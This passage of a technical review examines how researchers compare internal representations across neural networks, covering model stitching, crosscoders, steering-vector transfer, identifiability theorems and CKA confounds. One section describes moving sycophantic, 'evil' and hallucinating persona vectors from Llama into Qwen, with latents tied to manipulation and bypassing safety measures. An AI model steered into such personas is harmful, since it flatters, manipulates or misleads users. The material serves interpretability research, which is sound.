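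Mapping the smaller model's activations into the wider model's space and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This is weak evidence of shared features, because a wider space can hold an exact copy of a narrower one regardless of what the wider model represents there.

The maps can also carry individual directions from one model to the other. Adding a vector d to an activation h changes the mapped activation by

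(P(h + d) + c) − (Ph + c) = Pd

so a direction needs only the matrix P, and the offset c drops out. Chen and colleagues used this to move probes and steering vectors. They trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them to Pythia-160M's activations after mapping those down. The accuracy was similar to that of probes trained directly on the larger model. This is better evidence for the readout claim than two separately trained probes, because one formula worked for both models and the map between them was fitted without any of the task labels.

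Steering transferred less evenly. For each of several European languages, the researchers took the difference between Gemma 2 2B's average activations on that language and on English, using 100 sentence pairs from the European Parliament's proceedings. They mapped this steering vector into Gemma 2 9B and counted how often the model answered in the target language. For some languages the mapped vector worked about as well as one made in the larger model, and for others it hardly worked at all, with few cases in between. An average over languages would hide this split. The two models also come from one family, so steering might transfer less well between models from different developers.

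### Stitching noise into an image classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) present the strongest challenge to stitching in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network had learned to classify such images by colour and another by digit shape. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

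To rule out the possibility that the colour network had passed on information about shape, Smith and colleagues removed the digits, leaving plain coloured squares, and stitched a network trained on the squares into one trained on grey digits. The stitched model identified the colour classes with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own digits.

They then replaced the sender with random numbers. For each class they drew one random vector and made thousands of noisy copies of it. The next table gives the accuracy when they stitched such clusters into an ImageNet classifier, and when they stitched an ImageNet classifier, restricted to ten classes, into a network that recognises ten birds by their songs:

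| Stitch placed before | Noise into ImageNet | ImageNet into birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Final layer | 100% | 88.4% |
| Receiver on its own task | 76.1% | 78.0% |

Linear algebra explains why this works at the final layer. Suppose the sender's vectors form ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres m₁ to m₁₀, and t₁ to t₁₀ are typical vectors for the receiver's ten classes. Then there is a matrix W for which Wmᵢ = tᵢ for every class. This holds whether the clusters represent colours, photographs or nothing at all. Smith and colleagues also favour this explanation, and they found that accuracy fell as they added noise and the clusters became harder to separate. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 7 as an 8, which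 was easiest at its later layers.

These results cast the most doubt on stitches trained to produce the right labels. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to match activations on the same text, which is a harder test. Clusters of noise encode only an image's class, so no map could use them to predict how the receiver's representations of two dog photographs differ. But a map trained on activations can still rely on correlations in the data. If every 0 in the training set is red, a colour network's activations will predict much of a shape network's response to a 0.

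*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) traces the problem to invariances, the changes to an input that don't affect a model. A network that classifies by colour is invariant to the digit's shape, and standard stitching doesn't test for this. One way to test for it is to train the stitch on red 0s and green 1s, then run it on a red 1. If the sender represents only colour, the receiver will output 0.

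The same paper argues that training on labels is too forgiving and that matching activations is too strict, because it penalises errors that don't affect the receiver's later layers. It proposes training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations in all the later layers up to the second-to-last. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the way the stitch is trained affects whether large vision models with different training objectives and data can be stitched. Matching activations at the stitch, or training on the task, often lost accuracy, especially in early layers. Matching activations at the receiver's second-to-last layer made the same models reliably stitchable.

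A failed stitch is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, since training may not have found a suitable map. A successful stitch shows that a simple map can turn A's activations into something B's later layers can use on the tested inputs. It does not show that A's own later layers use that information, that both models get it from the same cues, or that their individual latents correspond. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests repeating the procedure with an untrained model in place of A to estimate how much of the success comes from the stitch itself.

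### Steering Qwen with vectors from Llama

Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering to test the shared latents of their crosscoder for Llama and Qwen. They began with three persona vectors, directions in Llama's activation space that make its answers sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucination. They had found these vectors without using the crosscoder. To translate a persona vector v, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it, w₁ to w₁₀, and averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors:

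vᴮ = (w₁d₁ᴮ + … + w₁₀d₁₀ᴮ) / (w₁ + … + w₁₀)

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original vector and added it to Qwen's activations.

| Persona | Highest similarity to one latent | Steered Llama | Steered Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Excessive agreement and flattery | Excessive agreement and flattery |
| Evil | 0.35 | Dark, nihilistic answers | Manipulative, predatory answers |
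| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Invented Nobel Prize winners | Invented Nobel Prize winners |

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the low similarities to confirm that the dictionary did not already contain these directions, and the transfer as strong evidence that the dictionary aligns the two models. The first point is right for single latents, since a similarity of 0.38 accounts for only 14% of a vector's squared length. But the similarities are far above chance. Among 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space, the closest to a given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.07. If the ten latents for each persona were at right angles to one another, they would together account for 54% to 73% of the persona vector's squared length. The true share is probably lower because some of the latents cover related topics.

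For the evil persona, those latents concern torture, manipulation, fraud and attempts to bypass safety measures. The experiment therefore tests whether latents for malicious text in Llama also make Qwen more likely to produce malicious text. The result is still useful causal evidence, because the crosscoder's training never required its decoder vectors to affect either model's output.

The hallucinating persona is harder to interpret. Its closest latents concern formal writing, corporate language, numbered lists and punctuation, along with one for satirical news. None of them obviously corresponds to making things up. Any large disturbance might cause a model to invent facts, so Qwen's fictional prize winners could result from the vector's length rather than its direction.

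The published examples only compare steered answers with unsteered ones, so they cannot rule this out. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show what disturbance alone does. Steering with a mismatched vector, built from the Qwen decoders of ten unrelated shared latents, would show whether the choice of latents matters. A comparison with a persona vector found directly in Qwen would show how much of the effect the translation preserves.

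The sample is also very small, with one illustrated example for each persona, one pair of models and one direction of transfer. With one success in one trial, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is 5%. Thirty successes in thirty trials would raise that bound to about 90%.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used 30 prompts to test two of the supposedly exclusive latents. Claude 4.1 Opus rated the answers from 1 to 5 at each steering strength. For the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the ratings rose and fell with the steering in Qwen but hardly changed in Llama. The latent for American exceptionalism had a strong effect in Llama and none in Qwen, where the ratings stayed at the bottom of the scale. These tests are much better than the persona examples because they measure a predicted effect over many prompts. But a latent reserved for Qwen has no decoder vector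 in Llama, so Llama has to be steered with a substitute, and the lack of an effect is only informative if that substitute is a good one.

### Scoring exclusivity with a linear map and a judge

To get such a stand-in for any latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a stitch between Llama and Qwen, following Chen and colleagues and without using the crosscoder. Their exclusivity score works as follows:

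1. Map the latent's decoder vector into the other model.
2. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the mapped one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Ask Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means highly exclusive.

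The researchers sampled 500 latents from each category and kept those that were active, interpretable and able to steer their own model clearly. Latents in the reserved parts of the dictionary had scores clustered at 5. The most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder scored 1 much more often. Shared latents had almost identical scores in the two crosscoders.

The score has the same weakness as a failed stitch, because a poor map alone can stop an effect from transferring. Even within the Gemma family, steering transferred well for only some languages. A random selection of latents with the maximum score of 5 includes latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django in Qwen. Both models very likely have these concepts, so the score may reflect only the limits of one linear map.

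The map itself may also be a problem. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula as written, the translated vector is Wd + b, whereas Chen and colleagues moved directions with the matrix alone. Because b is the same for every latent, a large b would make all the translated latents push the second model in nearly the same direction, and transfer would look worse than it is. In three of the five published examples, Qwen ended up repeating phrases about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, dialogue patterns and legal language. This could be an effect of b, or Qwen may simply break down this way under strong steering. Steering Qwen with b alone, and then with a random vector of the same length, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

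The judge's ratings are another source of uncertainty. In the example rated as nearly identical, Llama wrote about problems and time limits, while Qwen mostly repeated itself about the user, then produced fragments containing the words "question" and "problem". The researchers checked 25 ratings by hand for agreement with human judgement. Even if all 25 agreed, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11%. The judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, also wrote the latents' descriptions and decided which latents steered clearly enough to include, so its mistakes at different stages may not be independent.

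### Measuring a latent's importance for a task

Researchers can avoid a judge by choosing a task with a known right answer. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for grammar. They trained crosscoders on saved versions of a single model from different points in its training, using Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. Their tests required a verb to agree with its subject, and they measured each model's preference for the wrong form:

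m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A latent's indirect effect (IE) is the change in m when its activation is set to zero. A positive value means that the latent normally helps the model choose the correct verb. Running a separate ablation for each of 16,384 latents would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path between the ablated and the original activation. They then defined the relative indirect effect as

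RelIE = |IEᴮ| / (|IEᴬ| + |IEᴮ|)

RelIE has the same form as the relative decoder norm but uses effect on the task instead of length. Suppose a latent has decoder vectors of equal length in A and B, and removing it raises m by 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B. Its relative norm is 0.5, but its RelIE is 0.2, because A depends on it four times as much as B does.

In Pythia, a latent that detects the token "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The model may have stopped relying on this latent and then started again, or other latents may have temporarily taken over its role. A latent for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens.

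RelIE can also be misleading. Because it uses absolute values, a latent that helps A by 0.3 and harms B by 0.3 scores 0.5, the same as one that helps both equally. Distinguishing these cases requires reporting the signs as well. A latent with a negligible effect of 0.001 in each model also scores 0.5, but Bayazit and colleagues avoid this problem by examining only the ten latents with the largest effects at each point. RelIE also applies to one task at a time, so a latent with no effect on verb agreement may still matter for translation.

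They compared versions of the same model so that differences in tokenizer, data and training objective could not explain their results. The same calculation could work for unrelated models if both competing verbs are single tokens in each model, but the effect sizes may not match if one model is much better at the task.

### Same feature, different mechanism

Two models can depend on the same feature but use it differently. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, a 2023 study of small transformers that add numbers modulo 59. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 58, like hours on a clock. The models they analysed placed the numbers on circles, so that each number *a* had an angle θₐ.

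A model using the Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to find the angle of their sum:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

A model using the Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the model can work out the answer from the line. For example, points at 20° and 60° have a midpoint in the direction of 40°. Points at 200° and 240° have the same sum, once we subtract a full turn, and their midpoint lies on the same line in the opposite direction. Points at −50° and 130° also have that sum, but their midpoint is the centre itself, which gives no information. A Pizza model therefore needs several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

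Zhong and colleagues found the Clock algorithm for modular addition in a transformer with ordinary attention, and the Pizza algorithm in one whose attention weights were all equal. Both models represent the input numbers as points on circles, so comparing the circles could suggest that the models work the same way. Removing the circles would damage both models' answers, so the average effect of removing them could also hide the difference. Researchers can see the difference by measuring the effect separately for each pair of inputs. In the Pizza model, but not in the Clock model, a circle contributes less to the correct answer as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of it.

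The reverse can also happen, with models using the same kind of mechanism on different features. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, also from 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One such group consists of all the ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings gives a third. Mathematicians can represent each element *a* by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The researchers concluded that the networks learn such matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer *c* by

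tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

which is highest when *c* is the correct answer.

A group usually has several sets of matrices with this property, and networks trained from different random starting points learned different selections of them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore found support for a weak form of universality, in which networks draw on one family of features and circuits, but not for a strong form, in which they all learn the same ones. Even the weak conclusion depends on having identified the mechanism correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on the same kind of task and argued that these networks use a different algorithm, based on the group's subgroups.

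Both studies used tiny networks on tasks with exact mathematical structure. They show that networks can share features without sharing mechanisms, but they don't estimate how often this happens in large language models.

### A minimal causal test

A fair test of a shared latent intervenes on it in both models, with predictions made in advance and controls that match the intervention in size. For a crosscoder, it could work like this:

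1. Choose 100 shared latents at random and predict each one's effects from the text on which it fires. For a French latent, the prediction might be that removing it makes French words harder to predict but leaves Spanish ones alone.
2. On new text, subtract fdᴬ from A's activations and fdᴮ from B's. Record how the loss changes for 50 kinds of token, such as French nouns, Spanish nouns and computer code.
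3. Steer each model by adding its own decoder vector, scaled to the latent's highest natural activation, and record how the probabilities of the same 50 kinds of token change.
4. Repeat both interventions with a random vector of equal length, and with a different latent that fires on the same tokens and writes a vector of equal length.

Liu and Deng used a control like the last one within single models. They used a latent's decoder vector to predict which token it should promote most, then removed the latent and measured the change in that token's score. For the control, they removed another latent that was active at the same position and whose output vector was the same size. Across 16 sets of tests in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. This shows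 that the predictions were specific, though the control latents may well affect other tokens.

Researchers could compare two models by treating each latent's 50 effects as a profile. If a latent plays the same role in both models, its profile in A should be closer to its own profile in B than to those of the other 99 latents. Random guessing would find the right match 1% of the time, which provides a null baseline without using a language model as judge. Running the same test on two copies of one architecture trained from different seeds would give a seed baseline, showing how much of any shortfall is due to the change of architecture.

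The choice of token types limits what the test can detect. If A's French latent acts mainly on the word after a French noun and B's acts on the rest of the sentence, their average effects on French tokens could look the same. Separating the effects by distance from the noun would reveal the difference, just as separating results by the distance between the inputs distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza.

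## Why models may agree: theorems, shared data and shared inputs

The most interesting possible reason for two models to pass all of these tests is that any model that predicts text well has to represent it in much the same way. Several theorems describe when a task forces models to agree, but their conditions are much stricter than anything ordinary training guarantees. Two models can also pass for reasons that have little to do with universality. They may have learned from the same web pages, or one may have learned from the other's outputs. The structure that appears in both sets of activations may also already be present in the test sentences.

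### When identical outputs force similar representations

Most language models compute their predictions from the last layer in the same way. Let f(x) be the last layer's *M* activations for a text *x*, and let g(y) be a vector of the same length that the model has learned for token *y*. The probability that *y* comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result about pairs of such models with the same *M*. If both models give every token the same probability after every text, a single invertible matrix A relates their last layers, so that f′(x) = Af(x) for every *x*. The theorem also covers many image classifiers.

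The proof starts from two tokens, such as "chat" and "chien". Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator:

log p(chat | x) − log p(chien | x) = f(x) · (g(chat) − g(chien))

The left-hand side is the same in both models, so the right-hand side must be too. Repeating this for *M* pairs of tokens gives *M* equations, which we can write together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between token vectors. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) is a fixed matrix times f(x).

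Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition. It requires at least *M* + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in every direction. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have between 768 and 1,600 dimensions, depending on the model's size, so it should meet this condition easily.

The theorem supports the readout claim, because any linear readout from one last layer has an equivalent in the other. It does not support the geometry claim, because A can stretch some directions more than others, which may make CKA low. It also does not pick out individual features. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that the result relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true factors behind the data. The theorem can therefore also hold for two models that make the same mistakes.

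The theorem also covers only the last layer, while most of the crosscoders and SAEs in earlier sections read from middle layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much higher SVCCA scores for the last layer than for three earlier ones. This result fits the theorem but is not a strict test of it, because the models have different widths and different outputs. OpenAI also trained all four on the same collection of web pages.

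### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

Independently trained models never have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed that having close outputs does not guarantee that the theorem holds even approximately. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the probability that one of the models assigns to each output.

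Their counterexample is a classifier that places each class in its own cluster, with the class vectors g(y) pointing in different directions. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different order, so that classes that are neighbours in one model are far apart in the other. The researchers then lengthened all the class vectors, which makes both models more certain of the right answer without moving any cluster:

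| Length of class vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs become almost identical, but the representations remain unrelated. This happens because of tokens to which both models give very low probability. If model A gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and model B gives it 10⁻⁹, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9. That is a large difference in the equations above, but the token adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. A language model's last layer therefore depends on how it ranks thousands of implausible next tokens, and its training loss hardly constrains that ranking.

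Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional last layers. In one model, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA correlation of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't nearly equal, and the example shows only that equally good models can differ. The problem is also worse in two dimensions. With nine or more, the ten clusters can all be equally far apart, and changing their order is then just a rotation. Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so their tokens can't all be equally far apart.

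One distance between models' outputs does limit how much their representations can differ. It compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability, so unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0001. For the two CIFAR-10 models, the distance had to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations, so larger models may have more similar representations in practice even where the proof doesn't guarantee it.

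### Same function, different hidden layer

Earlier layers have even more freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much for a network with two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels. But the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, which can change the similarities between inputs.

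To show how far this can go, they chose weights that made the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The network still performed its task perfectly. They also rearranged the hidden layer of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image.

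Real networks do not learn arbitrary hidden representations, so something other than their function must constrain them. Braun and colleagues considered three possible constraints: performance on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights. Only robustness to noise in the weights constrained the hidden layer. The simplest example is a network that computes w₂w₁x, with w₂w₁ = 1. If *x* has a variance of 1 and both weights have a little random noise, the expected error is roughly proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 2 when both weights are 1, but 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1, although the network computes the same function.

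In larger linear networks, the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same table of similarities between inputs, so the CKA between any two of them is 1. Training methods that favour small weights push networks towards these solutions. Models may therefore agree for a reason that does not depend on shared data, though models trained without such methods might not agree. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, and the nonlinear results come from small networks trained on digits.

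Similar representations do not imply the same function either. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. How well this worked depended mostly on whether the networks' solutions were constrained or unconstrained, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

An invertible linear map can mix features together, so even Roeder and colleagues' theorem would not give two models the same list of features. Sparsity can remove this freedom. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, studied data that are sums of at most *k* out of *m* hidden directions, plus a little noise. In simplified form, their conditions for recovering the directions are:

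- No two different combinations of up to *k* directions produce the same vector.
- For each direction, the combinations in which it occurs have no other direction in common.
- Each of those combinations occurs often, with varied strengths.
- The learned dictionary has *m* entries and reconstructs every data point closely, using at most *k* of them.

Any dictionary that meets the last condition then contains the original directions, possibly reordered and rescaled, with an error proportional to the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has more than *m* entries, the guarantee may cover only some of the directions.

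Breaking these conditions produces problems that researchers have seen in SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues broke the first condition by confining 20 features to a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. New SAEs rarely recovered those features. The second condition fails if, say, French text in the training data is always legal text. A single latent for French legal text then works as well as two separate ones.

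The amount of data in the theorem is also far out of reach. Garfinkle and Hillar show that

N = m(k − 1) × C(m, k) + m

samples are enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* directions from *m*. For 10 directions with 2 active at a time, this is 460. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, it is more than 10¹⁸⁶. Much less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

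Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend this work to dictionaries that are too small, as SAEs for language models probably are. They assume that a representation is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features. If all combinations of these features occur, any smaller dictionary that still gives an exact description needs at least twice as many active entries for some inputs. Their main result, the recovery principle, is that a nearly optimal dictionary with *m* latents recovers every atom whose frequency is at least

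C × (total frequency of all atoms after the *m* most common)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. The theorem requires the right number of active latents, and no atom may always accompany another. A separate version covers hierarchies, such as French text and French recipes.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of *m*. For 16,384 latents, the guaranteed number is 128 divided by a constant of unknown size. SAEs recovered many more atoms in simulations. The principle could also explain why some latents vary between seeds, since it doesn't guarantee that rare atoms are recovered.

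Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger SAEs. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. Principal components, which also depend on the data, matched in at most 15% of cases.

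These tests compare dictionaries for the same model, so they support the stability of SAEs more than the universality of features. Peng and colleagues also suggest that different models may share the same atoms. Across the two models, SAEs with 131,072 latents had about 11,000 matching pairs with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary. At a threshold of 0.5, there were 27,000, or 21%. These matches fall far short of a common set of atoms, although imperfect dictionaries could hide some of the overlap. Peng and colleagues recommend testing the theory on other representations, such as the residual stream.

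For trained language models, the conditions of these theorems stand as follows:

| Condition | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Probabilities come from dot products with token vectors | Yes, for GPT-2 and models like it |
| Token vectors differ in every direction | Very likely, since there are many more tokens than dimensions |
| Both models have the same width and vocabulary | Only some pairs |
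| Both models give identical probabilities | Not if they were trained independently |
| Activations are exact sums of a few features | Unknown |
| Features are independent enough and occur in varied combinations | Unknown, and hard to check even with a known dictionary |

The theorems therefore do not prove that trained language models must share features. If the last two conditions held, comparisons of dictionaries would be easier to interpret, because each model would have one correct dictionary and a latent with no counterpart in the other model's dictionary would indicate a real difference between the models.

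### Other reasons for a high score

The best-documented reason to expect models to be similar is that they were trained on many of the same documents. Developers use overlapping copies of the public web, and researchers often deliberately choose models with the same training data. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared Pythia with Mamba, so that they could isolate the effect of architecture. Their result does not show that the two models would have learned the same features from different text. For example, both may have a latent for the wording of cookie notices only because their training data contained thousands of them.

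An auditor who wants to transfer a label from one model's latent to another's doesn't need to know why the latents match. But the claim that models converge because they represent the same world is weaker if they were trained on many of the same documents.

A second cause of agreement is a common origin. In distillation, developers train a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B this way, according to its 2024 report *Gemma 2*. The similarities that Lan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found between those two models could therefore come partly from training on larger models' outputs. Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires identical outputs, and distillation pushes a student towards matching its teacher's. The student's last layer may then resemble the teacher's even if the student would never have learned that representation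 from text alone. Shared starting weights, as in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, have an even more direct effect.

The third cause is the structure of the test inputs. If two untrained networks multiply a table of raw inputs Z, such as the pixels of *n* photographs, by random matrices W and V, their similarity tables are ZWWᵀZᵀ and ZVVᵀZᵀ. As the networks become wider, WWᵀ and VVᵀ both approach a multiple of the identity matrix, so both tables approach a multiple of ZZᵀ, the table of similarities between the photographs themselves. The CKA between the two untrained networks therefore approaches 1.

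Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, after finding that input structure could give even random networks high scores. Let K be a model's similarity table and K₀ that of the raw inputs. The correction subtracts the part of K that K₀ predicts:

K − aK₀, where a = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

It does the same for the other model and then compares what is left. As an illustration, if the CKA between each model and the raw inputs is 0.9, two models with nothing else in common will have a CKA of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. If their actual CKA is 0.9, the corrected score is

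(0.9 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.47

The correction depends on the choice of K₀. Pixel similarity captures brightness and layout, but it can miss that two photographs both show cars, because their pixels can be very different. For text, counting shared words would miss similarities in grammar. The correction can also remove too much. If both models represent brightness, they share that feature even though the raw pixels contain it too.

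### Whether agreement carries over to other inputs

Repeating a comparison on very different inputs can show how much the score depends on them. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) calculated CKA for every pair of 64 image models on 23 datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical images. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the model pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on the other.

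The mean correlation was 0.756, so pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on another. Scores on one dataset still leave roughly 40% of the variation in scores on another unexplained. The scores themselves also changed between datasets, especially for pairs in the middle of the range. Rankings from aircraft and medical images agreed poorly with those from most other datasets.

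The consistency of the scores depended mainly on the models' training objectives. Scores were most consistent for pairs of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent for pairs of an image–text model and a classifier trained on labels. Architecture mattered little, and the amount of training data seemed to matter less than the objective. But these factors are hard to separate in publicly available models. For example, only image–text models had been trained on the largest datasets.

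Models that performed similarly did not always have similar representations either. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, accurate models had more similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis may hold for some kinds of input but not others. A high score on 1,024 captioned photographs is therefore weak evidence that two models represent medical scans similarly.

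### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Permutation calibration cannot distinguish any of these causes from universality, because shuffling destroys every relationship between the models. A score above the shuffled scores therefore shows only that the models are related in some way. Two wide untrained networks would pass this test easily, because their CKA would be close to 1 on correctly paired photographs and, with enough photographs, close to 0 on shuffled ones. Models trained on the same documents, or a student and its teacher, would also pass, because shuffling destroys their relationship too.

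A better baseline for input structure is the score between untrained copies of the two models on the same inputs. To estimate the effect of shared documents, researchers could divide a corpus by website, so that no page appears in both halves, and train each architecture on each half. The results might look like these invented CKA scores:

| | Same half | Different halves |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.80 | 0.60 |
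| Different architectures | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Changing the documents makes a large difference here, but changing the architecture makes little. If the untrained copies scored 0.40, much of the remaining 0.58 could come from the inputs and the architectures alone. These differences are only a rough guide because the causes of a CKA score do not simply add up. Removing duplicates also matters because many websites copy the same articles.

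Some existing comparisons come close to this design. Kornblith and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which agreed mainly in their early layers. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with OpenLLaMA, which learned from text alone. Overlapping training documents cannot explain the modest agreement between the two models, but the captions given to OpenLLaMA in the comparison described the same photographs given to DINOv2.

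Researchers could measure how much similarity distillation adds by training the same student twice, once on a teacher's probabilities and once on plain text, and comparing both versions with the teacher. Without such an experiment, it is safest to compare models whose developers document that neither learned from the other or from a common teacher.

New test inputs are most informative when similarity between the raw inputs conflicts with similarity in meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, while "The dog bit the man" and its French translation have none in common. If two models place the original sentence closer to its translation than to the reversed sentence, shared words cannot explain their agreement. Shared training documents still could, so the test would be strongest with models trained on separate halves of a corpus.
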